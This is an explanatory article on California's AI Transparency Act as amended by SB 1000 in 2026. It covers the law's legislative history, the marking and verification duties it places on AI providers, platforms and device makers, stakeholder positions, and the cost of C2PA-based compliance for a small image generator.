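# California's SB 1000 and the AI Transparency Act

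## What California's AI Transparency Act requires

On September 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1000, which rewrote the California AI Transparency Act. The Act applies to people and companies that produce generative AI systems, which create pictures, video, sound or text. They must put a hidden mark in their systems' images, video and audio, and offer the public a free tool for checking the mark. These requirements used to cover only systems with more than a million monthly users, but SB 1000 extended them to every system the public can access in California. It also extended the marking requirement to AI-altered content, dropped a rule about visible labels, and changed what happens when a licensee disables the marks. Producers of AI systems that assist people with disabilities have until 2029 to comply. The new text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, took effect immediately.

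The Act is in California's Business and Professions Code, starting at section 22757. It began as *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024), or SB 942. State senator Josh Becker, a Democrat from Menlo Park, wrote both SB 942 and SB 1000.

### The problem behind the law

People have doctored photographs for nearly as long as they have taken them, but convincing fakes used to take skill and time. *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis of SB 1000 by the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a June hearing, argues that generative AI has removed most of that effort. In one example from Hong Kong, scammers used AI and publicly available footage of people at a multinational company to create moving likenesses of them for a video conference call. Everyone on the call except the victim was fake, including the chief financial officer, who appeared to order money transfers.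 The company lost $25.6 million.

The Act probably would not have stopped that fraud. Its checking tool works on a file or a link, and an employee in a live meeting may have neither. Criminals can also use software whose makers ignore California law. A mark is more useful once a clip is circulating and a journalist, a bank or a relative wants to know where it came from. In the press release *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), Senator Josh Becker's office conceded that transparency alone cannot prevent election misinformation or fraud, and presented the law as one more tool for voters and journalists.

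The committee described the state's plan as labeling AI-made content "fake", labeling a good share of real content "real", and showing the labels prominently online. AI companies mark what their systems make, camera makers will mark what their devices record, and large platforms will have to show users what the marks contain. "Fake" is slightly misleading shorthand because a mark records how a picture was made, not whether it deceives anyone, so an AI-made illustration in a children's book is treated the same as a forged news photo.

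### Marks, records and labels

Metadata is descriptive information about a file. A phone photo's metadata usually includes the camera model and the time the photo was taken, and often the place.

A watermark is a signal embedded in the pixels or sound of the content itself, where software can detect it. It resembles the watermark in a banknote, except that a program detects it instead of a person holding the note up to the light.

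Provenance data is information on where a piece of content came from and how it has changed since. In Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026), a local news report, Becker compares the hidden information to a "nutrition list" of ingredients. SB 1000 narrowed the legal term to data in a format that complies or works with a widely adopted specification from an established standards body. A private format that only its creator's software can read no longer qualifies.

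A latent disclosure is a machine-readable mark, invisible to viewers, that identifies the AI system used to create a file. For example, if someone generates a picture of a flooded street, the image file carries the company's name, the system's name and version, and the time it was created. The Act does not prescribe a technique, so the company could store this record in metadata, a watermark or both.

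A manifest disclosure is a label that a person can see or hear, such as the words "AI-generated" in the corner of the flooded street image or a spoken notice at the start of an audio clip. Until September the Act defined "manifest" as easily perceived by a person and "latent" as present but not manifest. SB 1000 deleted both definitions but kept the duty to include a latent disclosure, so readers now have to rely on the ordinary meaning of "latent".

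### Checking for a mark is different from guessing

The free tool must let a user assess whether the provider's own system created or altered an image, a video or a recording, which it can do by looking for the provider's mark. General-purpose "AI detectors" have a much harder task because they must work on any file, marked or not, and estimate from its patterns how likely it is that some AI made it.

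A result of "no mark found" is therefore weak evidence of an image's origin. The image may be a genuine photograph, come from another company's system, or have lost its mark. The committee's staff warned that common screenshot and compression tools can strip watermarks fairly easily. A positive result is firmer evidence, though someone can still run a real photograph through a generator and get it back with a mark. SB 942 had called the tool an "AI detection tool", which encouraged people to expect that it could identify any AI-generated file. The replacement name in SB 1000, "disclosure verification tool", is more accurate, though clumsier.

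The Act's definition of a generative AI system covers software that produces text as well as images, video and audio. Anyone who creates, codes or otherwise produces such a system is a "covered provider" if the public can use it in California. However, the marking and checking duties apply only to images, video, audio and mixtures of them, so a chatbot's maker must ensure that an illustration carries a mark but need not mark the essay around it. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* pointed out this difference between the definition and the duties when the Act began, and SB 1000 left it in place.

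The Legislature did not explain why it left out text. The reason was probably technical, since the committee's staff saw progress on standards for watermarking images and video but thought it far less clear how to watermark text. A company whose system generates only text still meets the definition of a covered provider, and the act does not expressly exempt it from offering a checking tool, even though the tool would have nothing to detect.

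### Who owes what, and from when

The duties start in stages. SB 942 originally set the first duties to begin on January 1, 2026. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), or AB 853, moved that date to August 2, 2026 and added duties for platforms, hosting sites and makers of recording devices. Becker's release gives August 1, but the statutory date is August 2. Related European Union rules began the same day.

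AB 2713 also affects the calendar. Newsom signed it on the same day as SB 1000, and it rewrote the platform duties before they took effect. The platform entry below follows the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), not the older wording of AB 853.

| Who | What they owe | From when |
|---|---|---|
| Covered providers | Put a latent disclosure in images, video and audio; offer a free disclosure verification tool; tell licensees about their obligations | Now. Providers above a million monthly users have had duties since August 2, 2026; the rest since September 30, 2026 |
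| Third-party licensees (people or companies that use a provider's system under a license) | On notice that their altered system breaks the Act, fix it or stop using it, and report back | Now, under SB 1000's rules of September 30, 2026 |
| Large online platforms (public social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and search engines with more than 2,000,000 unique monthly users in the past 12 months) | Detect provenance data in a widely adopted format; show whether it identifies content as AI-made or camera-captured; let users inspect it; avoid knowingly stripping it | January 1, 2027 |
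| GenAI hosting platforms (sites that offer the code or trained parameters of generative AI systems for download) | Not knowingly offer a system that fails to place the required disclosures | January 1, 2027 |
| Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders | Give users the option of a latent disclosure naming the maker, the device and the time, and embed such disclosures by default | January 1, 2028, for devices first produced for sale in California from that date |
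| Providers of AI systems that mainly serve as assistive technology | Meet the same duties as other covered providers | January 1, 2029 |

Assistive technology means equipment, products or services that increase, maintain or improve the functional capabilities of people with disabilities. Starting in 2029, every generative AI provider's latent disclosure must indicate whether the system that generated the content is mainly assistive.

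Device makers have the weakest obligation in the table. They must comply only as far as is technically feasible and consistent with widely adopted specifications, and they don't have to change phone models already on sale in 2027. Many genuine photographs will therefore carry no mark for years, so a missing mark will remain weak evidence of how an image was made.

### The Act before and after SB 1000

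*California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a client alert published by the law firm Morrison Foerster the day after the signing, describes the old and new duties one by one. The table lists the main changes, and its "before" column shows the Act as it stood just before the signing.

| Item | Before SB 1000 | After SB 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of provider | More than 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users | Any size |
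| Name of the free tool | AI detection tool | Disclosure verification tool |
| Source of the tool | No express option to rely on someone else's | The provider's own, or a qualifying third party's |
| Grounds for limiting access to the tool | Demonstrable security risks to the AI system | The same, plus malicious misuse of the tool |
| Personal details in the tool's results | Never | Only with the express consent of the person concerned |
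| Personal data from people who use the tool | No collecting or keeping it, except contact details from users who opt in | Only what compliance strictly requires, with a similar opt-in for contact |
| Visible label | Provider must offer users the option | No duty |
| Content that needs a hidden mark | Content the system created | Content the system created or altered, apart from minor modifications |
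| Facts in the mark | Provider, system and version, time and date, unique identifier | The same, plus whether the system created or altered the content; from 2029, whether it is mainly assistive |
| Durability of the mark | Permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, where feasible | Also extraordinarily difficult to tamper with, if not permanent |
| Role of technical feasibility | Limits the mark's contents and durability | Limits the whole marking duty |
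| Industry standards | Mark must be consistent with them | Mark must comply or work with them |
| Licensee who disables the marks | Provider revokes the license within 96 hours of finding out | Provider has 72 hours to end the authorization or send a notice; the licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop |
| Assistive technology | No special treatment | Outside the Act until January 1, 2029 |
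| Entertainment exemption | Exclusively non-user-generated video games, television, streaming, films and interactive experiences | Exclusively non-user-generated video games |
| Civil penalty | $5,000 per violation | The same, plus $50,000 for falsely presenting a system as assistive |

Much of the tool stayed the same when its name changed. It must still be free, accept an uploaded file or a link, and work for people who do not visit the provider's website. It must also report any system provenance data it finds, meaning facts about the device, system or service used, or about authenticity, that no one could reasonably tie to a particular user.

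*California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), Governor Newsom's announcement of the day's signings, presents SB 1000 as strengthening the Act. The bill does widen the Act's reach, since the marking duty now applies to small companies as well as large ones, and to AI edits as well as wholly synthetic pictures. If someone takes a real photograph of a rally and has an AI system double the crowd, the provider must mark the result. The old duty covered only "AI-generated" content that the system had "created", so it was doubtful whether it applied to such an edit. Cropping or brightening the photograph does not trigger the duty, because SB 1000 lists both among eight minor modifications.

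In other respects the Act became less strict. Users lost their right to a visible label. SB 942 required a provider to include a hidden mark in every image its system created, and technical infeasibility could excuse only a mark that was incomplete or less durable. SB 1000 applies the words "to the extent it is technically feasible" to the entire duty. A provider could now argue that it owes no mark for a kind of file that cannot be adequately marked. The courts would have to decide how far that argument goes.

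### Why SB 1000 took effect at once

Most bills that a California governor signs in one year take effect on January 1 of the next, according to GovBuddy. An urgency statute takes effect immediately. The state constitution allows this only for laws "necessary for the immediate preservation of the public peace, health, or safety". The Legislature must state the facts behind the urgency in the bill, and two-thirds of each house must approve it. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) therefore lists 27 votes as the number needed in the 40-member Senate.

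The Legislature's stated reason for SB 1000's urgency clause was that people need to be able to verify where online content came from in order to combat misinformation about health and elections, fraud and extortion. The old version of the Act was also due to start on August 2, and in June the committee's staff described the clause as a way to update the Act as soon as the governor signed the bill. Without the clause, large providers would have had to run the old detection tool and offer the visible label until the end of the year, then rework both in January.

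Providers already covered by the Act were subject to its old rules for about two months before SB 1000 was signed. The quick change was less welcome for small providers, because a company with a few thousand users went from having no duties under the Act on September 29 to having nearly all of them on September 30.

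## From SB 942 to AB 853 to SB 1000

In 2024 the Legislature passed SB 942, which required large AI companies to mark the content their systems generate. In 2025 it passed AB 853, which required online platforms to show those marks to users. By 2026 Becker doubted that the platforms would read all of the marks, and he wrote SB 1000 largely for that reason.

### SB 942: marking what AI makes

Becker introduced SB 942 on January 17, 2024, with a single sentence declaring the Legislature's intent to give consumers an easy way to tell whether generative AI had created images, audio, video or text. A full draft followed on March 20. *Bill Text* (2024), on the legislation-tracking site LegiScan, shows both versions.

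The March draft went much further than the law that passed. It would have required an unavoidable, visible notice on AI-generated images, video and text. The free detection tool would have had to cover text as well as pictures and sound. Companies would also have had to register with the state's Department of Technology and give it a link to their tool. The department would have published all the links in one registry, and could have charged a fee for this. Every two years, it would have reviewed the marking rules and recommended changes to the Legislature.

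Becker had taken much of this from the AI Labeling Act of 2023, a federal bill by Senators Schatz and Kennedy, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April 16 hearing. At that point, no organization had registered support for Becker's bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups (TechNet, NetChoice and the Computer and Communications Industry Association) opposed it.

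The opponents' coalition was only partly right when it wrote that companies could not comply because no program could watermark text. The draft required a hidden mark in images, audio and video, but for text it required a visible notice and some identifying metadata. The detection tool was the harder problem because it had to tell people to what extent a company's system had written a given passage. Without a mark in the words, the company would have had to guess or keep a record of everything its system wrote.

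The coalition also doubted that marks on images would last. It cited researchers at the University of Maryland who had broken every watermarking method then available and added false watermarks to images. Becker replied that watermarks would not prevent all abuse but would provide "a measure of protection against harm".

Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, offered to support the bill if Becker removed the tool and the registry. It argued that detection tools were too unreliable for the state to endorse, citing a leading detector that had rated sections of the United States Constitution as highly likely to be AI-generated. This was a strong objection for text, but for marked images the tool would only need to check for the mark.

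Becker dropped the registry first. CalMatters' *SB 942* (2024), which collects the official summaries of successive drafts, shows the deletion in the May 16 version, the next after March's. The Senate passed that version 32 to 1 on May 21, when the bill still covered AI-generated text and required a visible notice.

Both were removed in the Assembly. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amendments that turned the visible notice into an option for users. The committee's staff wrote that text was removed because embedding disclosures in it was "not yet feasible at scale". They also noted that the committee's amendments covered images, video, audio and "other digital content", and that a court might read "other digital content" to include text. Becker removed the phrase in a later draft.

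The June amendments also required the hidden mark to record which parts of a file AI had created or altered. That requirement was removed before the final vote and has not been restored. If someone uses AI to replace one face in a crowd photograph, the mark must now disclose that an AI system altered the picture, but it need not identify which face was replaced.

The committee's staff considered the hidden mark "more important by far" than the visible one. They noted that the bill carefully avoided the word "watermark" and left the technique open so that companies could go beyond the legal minimum. A competing bill, AB 3211 by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, a Democrat from Oakland, was more prescriptive. It specified watermarks and covered camera makers and social media platforms as well as AI companies. AB 3211, which did not become law, attempted the state's entire labeling plan, while SB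 942 attempted only the first part, the marking of AI content.

SB 942 passed the Assembly on August 28, 2024, with 73 votes, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day. LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) shows a Senate roll call of 35 to 2, although the status line on the same page shows 34 to 2. Newsom signed the bill on September 19, and companies had until January 1, 2026, to prepare.

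### AB 853: getting the marks in front of users

SB 942 put duties only on AI companies and their licensees. A social network could strip the hidden record from a picture when someone uploaded it, or keep the record where no user would look. To check the picture, a user would have to suspect that AI had made it, guess which company's system was used, and find that company's tool.

Wicks returned to the problem in 2025 with AB 853. The bill extended the Act to large online platforms, sites that offer AI systems for download and makers of recording devices, adding the parts of the state's plan that SB 942 had left out. LegiScan's *CA AB853* (2025) lists Becker and Assemblymember Rick Zbur as co-sponsors, so the bill was not a rival to SB 942. The Assembly gave it final approval on September 12, by 60 votes to 4.

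In *California Governor signs key artificial intelligence transparency bill into law*, Consumer Reports welcomed AB 853 as a way to make it easier to tell authentic content from AI-generated content online. Its policy analyst Grace Gedye stressed that scammers use deepfakes.

AB 853 also postponed the whole Act by seven months, to August 2, 2026. The bill contains no explanation for the delay, but the Legislature may have chosen the date to match the European Union's marking rules.

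As enacted, Wicks's AB 853 amended the Act's definitions, penalties and start date, and added a section for each of the three new groups. It left the AI companies' existing duties, in SB 942's sections on marks and detection tools, unchanged. The rules for how companies made their marks therefore came from SB 942, while the rules for which marks a platform had to look for came from AB 853.

Newsom signed AB 853 on October 13, 2025, and issued a signing message (Governor of California, 2025). *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025), an alert from the law firm O'Melveny, quotes him as writing that stakeholders still saw "implementation challenges that could lead to unintended consequences". He encouraged the Legislature to "enact follow-up legislation in 2026", before the Act took effect, to deal with "these technical feasibility issues".

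A signing message has no legal force. The state constitution provides only for veto messages, as Micheli (2025) explained in *2025 Session Governor Bill Signing Messages*, but the Legislature generally follows the guidance in signing messages anyway. In this case it passed AB 2713, which revised the platform duties that AB 853 had created, and SB 1000, which mainly revised the older duties of AI companies. O'Melveny's lawyers had expected new legislation before August 2026, but it came later than they expected.

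### SB 1000: the route through the Legislature

Becker introduced SB 1000 on February 9, 2026. The dates and votes below come from the bill history at CalMatters.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| February 9 | Becker introduces the bill | |
| March 26 | Becker amends it | |
| April 13 | Senate privacy committee approves it | 8–1 |
| May 14 | Senate Appropriations Committee approves it | 5–0 |
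| May 19 | Senate passes it | 33–1 |
| June 9 | Becker amends it again | |
| June 16 | Assembly privacy committee approves it | 15–0 |
| July 1 | Assembly Appropriations Committee approves it | 10–0 |
| August 21 | Assembly suspends one of its rules, then amends the bill | 55–17 on the rule |
| August 25 | Assembly passes it | 72–0 |
| August 27 | Senate accepts the Assembly's changes | 40–0 |
| September 30 | Newsom signs it as Chapter 861 | |

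The only substantial split was in a procedural vote on the Assembly rule. Senator Jones voted no in committee, and Senator Choi voted no on the Senate floor in May. By the end of August, nobody in either house was voting against the bill.

Several of the bill's largest changes were in the February draft and stayed in every later version. They removed the million-user threshold and the visible-label option, renamed the tool, and added an urgency clause. Becker rewrote the rules on licensees and on assistive technology more than once before August.

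In February Becker proposed limiting the entertainment exemption to games that could not produce highly realistic images. After negotiations with industry and the Assembly committee, he withdrew the change in June and left the old exemption in place. The August amendments then narrowed the exemption to games alone, without the condition about realism, so it would no longer cover streaming services.

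### The mismatch between the marks and the platforms

Becker's main argument for SB 1000 was that the two earlier laws did not fit together. AB 853 required platforms to detect provenance data only if it complied with "widely adopted specifications adopted by an established standards-setting body". He argued that SB 942 did not require AI companies to produce marks that met such specifications. Companies could therefore invent marking methods that platforms would not read, and users would never see the information.

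Suppose a large image company designed its own secret watermark under the old rules, and its detection tool reads the watermark reliably. In January 2027, someone posts one of the company's pictures on a big social network. The network's software checks only for data in formats that standards bodies have adopted, so it misses the watermark and shows the user nothing about where the picture came from. The law doesn't require the network to do more.

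Becker overstated how much SB 942 had left open. In his statement to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he wrote that the law did not require the embedded information to be consistent or interoperable with widely adopted standards. But SB 942, as passed, did require the hidden mark to be "consistent with widely accepted industry standards", so a company using its own nonstandard watermark might already have been breaking the law.

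There was still a gap, because a mark can be consistent with industry standards, meaning as durable and informative as other companies' marks, even if no one else's software can read it. The phrase "industry standards" is also loose and might include common practices that no standards body has written down. AB 853 used a much narrower test for platforms, so the social network could have ignored the image company's watermark even if the company could argue that it met the looser test.

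Becker's first draft would have made this worse. The February version deleted SB 942's line about industry standards. It let a mark depart from those standards as long as the company's own tool could detect it, which would have expressly allowed the private watermark in the example. The draft also redefined provenance data as information in a standard format, which conflicted with allowing nonstandard marks. The March 26 amendments brought back a standards requirement in a stricter form. A mark now had to be "compliant or interoperable" with the standards. The argument depended on interoperability, which concerns whether other people's software can use the mark.

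The final wording does not fully close the gap. The marking duty refers to "widely recognized industry standards", while the new definition of provenance data uses AB 853's phrase about specifications from an established standards-setting body. A company could still rely on a format that the industry recognizes but no formal body has adopted. This may matter little if most companies settle on the same format. The most likely candidate is the format from C2PA, an industry coalition that publishes a technical standard for signed provenance records. ForensicVB LLC, which supported SB 1000, said the bill fit existing approaches such as C2PA's specifications.

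### Supporters with conditions

No organization registered opposition to SB 1000. TechNet's position changed the most from 2024, when it opposed SB 942. Its position on SB 1000 was "support if amended", which means it would back the bill if particular changes were made. Legislative staff do not count a group with this position as an opponent.

TechNet had good reason to bargain. SB 942 was already law, so defeating SB 1000 would have left its members with the old text, including the duty to offer visible labels, which TechNet called "unfeasible". In June it praised the bill for preferring hidden marks and asked for three changes:

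- an exemption for systems that companies provide to other businesses, since a provider may know nothing about what its customers generate;
- more freedom to use operational data for maintaining and improving the verification tool;
- rules that bind licensees directly, so that model developers would not have to police them.

The August amendments met most of its last request by requiring a licensee to act after receiving a notice from the provider. The final text has no business exemption and keeps strict limits on personal data from the tool.

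The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy (CITED) also said it would support the bill if it was amended. It liked the extension to AI companies of every size and the removal of the vague term "interactive experiences" from the entertainment exemption. It mainly objected to losing the visible-label option, and it won no concession on that point. In April it had also asked for a more precise description of the minor edits that do not trigger the marking duty. By June the list had moved in that direction, dropping "resampling" and changing "resizing" to "file resizing", but CITED was still asking for refinements at the June hearing.

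Disability Rights California asked for an exemption for audio-based assistive technology. In June, Becker offered only to include an extra piece of information in the hidden mark, because he feared an outright exemption would help people evade the law. The August amendments added the exemption that lasts until 2029.

Two advocacy organizations, the Transparency Coalition and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, supported the bill without conditions. The Transparency Coalition, which had also backed SB 942, argued that marking technology was still developing and that people needed clear information to judge how trustworthy content was and where it had probably come from. Its letter begins with the same sentence as Senator Josh Becker's statement, and in a release from Becker, its co-founder Jai Jaisimha spoke of supporting legislators "in crafting and passing" the Act. The coalition's support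 is therefore better read as a partner's endorsement than as an outside review.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy, writing about an earlier version of the bill, welcomed the removal of the user threshold and the expanded contents of the hidden mark. It also described the renamed tool as a shift from "passive detection to active and embedded disclosure". That overstates the change, because SB 942 already required embedded marks.

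The records differ on the conditional supporters' final positions. CalMatters's table lists TechNet and CITED under plain "Support". The Assembly committee's June analysis quotes their letters and records both as "support if amended", so it is the better evidence for that date. The Senate floor analysis of August 25 names only ForensicVB, the Transparency Coalition and the Center for AI and Digital Policy as supporters, and it reports no opposition. TechNet, CITED and Disability Rights California are on neither list. The lack of formal opposition doesn't show that the groups with conditions were satisfied, and CITED plainly had not got what it most wanted.

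### The missed deadline and two months under the old rules

SB 1000 was meant to change the Act before anyone had to comply with it. In June, the Assembly committee's staff still described the bill as an update "prior to that law going into effect on August 2nd". It reached the Assembly floor on July 2, a month before that date, and still needed a two-thirds vote there, the Senate's agreement to the Assembly's changes and Newsom's signature.

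The Assembly took no further action until August 21. Much of the wait was probably due to the Legislature's summer recess, which is usually in July. Negotiations may explain some of the rest, since the August 21 amendments dealt with licensees and assistive technology, and groups had asked for changes on both subjects in June.

The old version of the Act therefore came into force on August 2. AB 853 sets the date ("This chapter shall become operative on August 2, 2026"), and SB 1000 did not amend that section, so the August 1 date in Becker's release is an error.

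For 59 days, from August 2 to September 29, large providers had to follow SB 942's original rules. Before the end of August, both houses had voted to abolish one of those rules, the duty to offer a visible label.

A large company therefore had to choose between building a label feature for a duty that would probably end within weeks and breaking the law in the meantime. SB 1000 gave some protection to companies that skipped the feature. If the attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel had sued before the new law took effect, the case could not continue unless the conduct also violated the new text. A suit filed in August over a missing label option would have had to end on September 30. A suit over a failure to put hidden marks in AI-made images could continue if the marks were technically feasible, because the new text also requires them.

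The protection covers only lawsuits filed before September 30. SB 1000 has no similar protection for a company sued in October over a label missing in August. The company could argue that the Legislature probably did not mean to end the earlier lawsuits while allowing later ones over the same conduct, but it would have to persuade a court.

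## A small image generator and the end of the million-user threshold

A hypothetical two-person company runs a website that turns written descriptions into pictures for children's books. The pair started with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, and trained it a little further on their own drawings. About 20,000 people use the site each month.

The company had no obligations under the AI Transparency Act until September 30, 2026, when Newsom signed SB 1000. From that day, it had to put a latent disclosure in every new picture and give the public a free way to check for it, or risk a $5,000 penalty for each day it failed to do so. SB 1000 has no grace period for small providers. The founders could have read the final wording from August 27, when the Senate accepted the Assembly's last changes, but for the next 34 days they could not know whether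 or when Newsom would sign it.

The words "to the extent it is technically feasible" probably do not excuse a company that is short of time and money, because they concern what technology can do, and other companies already mark images. A company could argue cost more easily under the old text, which required the mark to carry its list of facts only as far as was "technically feasible and reasonable". SB 1000 deleted "and reasonable", as the drafts collected by CalMatters show. The duty to offer a checking tool has no feasibility exception, although the company may send users to someone else's tool.

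The sign-up form is a less obvious problem. A provider may not make access to its generator depend on personal information "beyond what is strictly necessary to comply with this chapter". Read literally, this would stop the company from requiring an email address or a payment card, since it needs neither to mark a picture. It's hard to believe the Legislature meant to ban subscriptions. The March draft tied the limit only to a user's consent to include personal details in a file's record, but the June amendments replaced that with the broader wording. A court would probably look for a narrower reading, but the founders can't rely on that.

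### The definition, word by word

The Act defines a covered provider as a "person" that "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that is "publicly accessible" in California. It does not define "person", but in legal usage the word normally includes both individuals and companies, so a hobbyist working alone can be a covered provider.

The three verbs describe making a system, not offering one. "Codes" could be very broad, because writing software around someone else's model might be enough. "Otherwise produces" is a catch-all, though courts often interpret such a phrase in light of the specific words before it. Read that way, it would include training a model or assembling a system from parts, but perhaps not merely renting out a finished one. The definition sets no minimum amount of work.

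"Publicly accessible" has no definition either. The company's location doesn't matter, so the Act covers a site run from Lisbon if people in Fresno can use it. A password probably makes no difference if anyone can register. Invite-only systems are harder to classify. The Senate privacy committee's staff quoted an article about Sora 2, an OpenAI video app that reached a million downloads in five days despite being invite-only. It would be odd to call that app private, but a test version shared with forty friends is hardly public, and the Act sets no number of users at which an invite-only system becomes public.

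The old million-user threshold was not always simple to apply. It counted a system's "monthly visitors or users" without specifying whether they had to be in California. It is also hard to count the users of a model that people download and run on their own computers.

### A fine-tune, a demo, an app and a chatbot

Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, by training it further on photographs of old trams, then posts the result online for anyone to download. *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, a blog post written for software engineers while the bill awaited its Assembly vote, concluded that every duty in the Act would apply to the hobbyist personally.

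That is probably right. The Senate committee's staff wrote that removing the threshold would put the duties on "those who download and modify open-source systems", which describes the hobbyist. The hobbyist could argue that a file of parameters is not a "system" until someone runs it. The Act's definition of hosting platforms gives this some support, since it treats "model weights" as part of a system, but the argument would exempt most of the people the staff had in mind. If the hobbyist keeps the model on a home computer, nobody else can use it and the Act does not apply. It is less clear whether the Act covers someone who puts an unaltered copy of Stable Diffusion on a public website, because that person has coded a website but perhaps not the AI system behind it.

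A university laboratory that lets outsiders try its image generator is also a covered provider, since the Act has no exception for research, teaching or free services. Limiting the demo to campus accounts would probably take it outside the definition. Public universities may also be able to argue that the Act doesn't apply to them. The state's Department of Technology told the Senate Appropriations Committee that the department itself would not be a covered provider, but the committee's analysis does not explain why. If the reason is that a state body is not a "person", the University of California could make the same argument, but a private university such as Stanford could not. If the department only meant that it makes no public generator, its answer doesn't help either university.

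Many small AI companies don't train their own models. Their apps send a customer's request through a programming interface to a larger firm's model, then display the image it returns. Such an app may or may not count as a generative AI system under the act. Its maker coded it, and the public can generate images with it, but the definition also refers to "the system's training data", which fits the larger firm's model better than an app with no training data of its own.

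This matters less than it might seem, because the larger firm must mark the picture if the public can reach its system, so the picture should arrive already marked. But if the app maker is also a covered provider, its own name must be in a mark too. The cautious course is to keep the larger firm's record and add an entry. This is allowed under the standard from C2PA, the industry coalition for signed provenance records, which are called Content Credentials. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) recommends editing with tools that can extend the existing history. The app maker should also test its own software, since re-exporting a picture through a program that removes metadata can destroy the record.

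A text-only chatbot fits the definition but produces nothing that needs a mark. If a small company adds a voice that reads the chatbot's answers aloud, the system generates audio, and the company now has to mark the recordings from the day it launches the feature. Before September 30, it could have waited until it had more than a million users.

### Services sold only to businesses

A company that sells image generation only to other businesses can argue that its system is not publicly accessible, especially if each customer has to negotiate a contract. The argument is weaker if any business can open an account online, and very weak if a customer builds the generator into a shopping app that anyone can use.

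TechNet, a technology trade group, did not want its members to depend on that argument. In June 2026 it asked for "a clear exemption for business-to-business uses". In its letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted, TechNet warned that providers could be liable for what their customers generate, despite having "no knowledge of, control over, or intent regarding the specific content produced".

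The Legislature did not grant the exemption. The only exemptions in the final text are for video games and, until 2029, for assistive technology.

TechNet's point about knowledge was not very strong. A provider doesn't need to know what a picture shows to mark it, because software can mark an advertisement and a forgery in the same way. The provider is penalized for omitting the mark, whatever the picture shows. Control is a more serious problem, because a customer who runs the system on its own computers may be able to turn the marks off. SB 1000 addresses part of this by requiring the provider to act only when it knows that an identifiable licensee has altered the system. A general exemption would also have left a large gap, because businesses publish their AI-made advertisements.

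### The case for dropping the threshold

In his statement to the Senate, Becker defended the change by citing the "low implementation cost of current provenance standards" compared with the cost of developing a model. He gave no figures, and the version of his statement in the Assembly's analyses omits that sentence. The Senate committee's staff gave the other official reason, which was that the duties should apply to people who download and modify open systems.

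These two reasons are hard to reconcile. Marking is cheap compared with training a large model from scratch, but people who modify open models did not pay for that training. The two founders got most of their model for free, so the absolute cost of marking is the more useful measure for them.

The argument for including people who modify open models is stronger, because a service can do serious harm with fewer than a million users. Under the old rules, someone could take a large company's model, remove the marking software and serve 900,000 people a month without having any obligations under the Act. The Assembly committee's staff wrote that open-source models had made fake sexual images cheaper and easier to produce. Citing a San Francisco court complaint, they reported that "nudification" sites, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes, had more than 200 million visits in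 the first half of 2024.

But the people who run such sites are the least likely to obey a marking law, and a hidden mark does little for a girl whose classmates already know the picture is fake. Removing the threshold gives government lawyers another claim against these operators, but most of the compliance work falls on small companies that were not causing the problem.

A short delay for small providers would have kept the bill's wider reach and given them time to prepare. In June the Assembly committee's staff suggested delaying a different item, the disclosure about assistive technology, so that existing marking tools could be adapted. Becker postponed that disclosure to 2029, but small providers had to comply at once.

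### What marking costs a small company

Much of what the founders need is free. C2PA charges no license fee for its standard. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard, is free to join, and its *Membership* page offers free open-source software for creating, checking and displaying Content Credentials.

The founders also need a signing certificate so that other companies' software will trust their records. The certificate is a digital credential that identifies the product that signed a record, and software can use the signature to detect later tampering. SSL.com, which issues certificates, started a free tier in spring 2026. Its product page, *Sign content credentials that travel with every photo, video and document*, lists one basic certificate, valid for a year, and 2,500 trusted timestamps. Another SSL.com page, *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates*, by chief executive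 Leo Grove, lists 10,000 timestamps.

Neither 2,500 nor 10,000 timestamps would be enough for this company. If each of the 20,000 users makes one picture a month, the site produces about 660 pictures a day. With one timestamp per picture, 2,500 would last four days and 10,000 about two weeks. The founders would then probably have to pay or find another supplier. A timestamp proves that the signature was made while the certificate was valid, and without one, the record stops validating when the certificate expires. The information would still be in the file, but checking software might no longer trust it, and it is unclear whether such a record would be "permanent" enough for the Act.

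The certificate also has a condition that costs time. SSL.com can issue it only for a product that has passed C2PA's conformance program, which checks whether the product follows the standard and protects its signing keys. SSL.com's guide, *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, describes the steps:

1. The company fills in a form expressing interest.
2. It signs a legal agreement with C2PA.
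3. It demonstrates that its product writes records correctly, and documents how it creates, stores and protects its keys.
4. After C2PA approves the product, SSL.com verifies the company's identity and business registration before issuing the certificate.

This could not happen in a day. According to C2PA, the program opened on June 4, 2025, and had approved 54 products from 31 companies by May 14, 2026. More than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and there was a queue. At the first year's pace, approving those companies alone would take more than three years, although C2PA expects the number of approvals to rise sharply. The checks may also become more demanding. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), a summary of a talk on the program, describes a plan to rely at first on applicants' own statements about their infrastructure and move toward independent confirmation.

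The Act requires a mark that complies or works with "widely recognized industry standards", but it does not require C2PA conformance or even the use of C2PA. C2PA lets companies declare for themselves that they follow its standard, so the founders could start signing pictures with the free software while they waited in the queue. A checker that finds such a record intact would report it as "valid" but not "trusted", because the signer is not on C2PA's list. The founders would have a good argument that they comply with the Act, but C2PA warns that records from products outside its conformance program may not always work with other software.

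The company may also need a watermark in addition to signing, which would add to the cost. The Act requires a mark that is extraordinarily difficult to remove, and C2PA acknowledges that a screenshot can strip the record that signing embeds.

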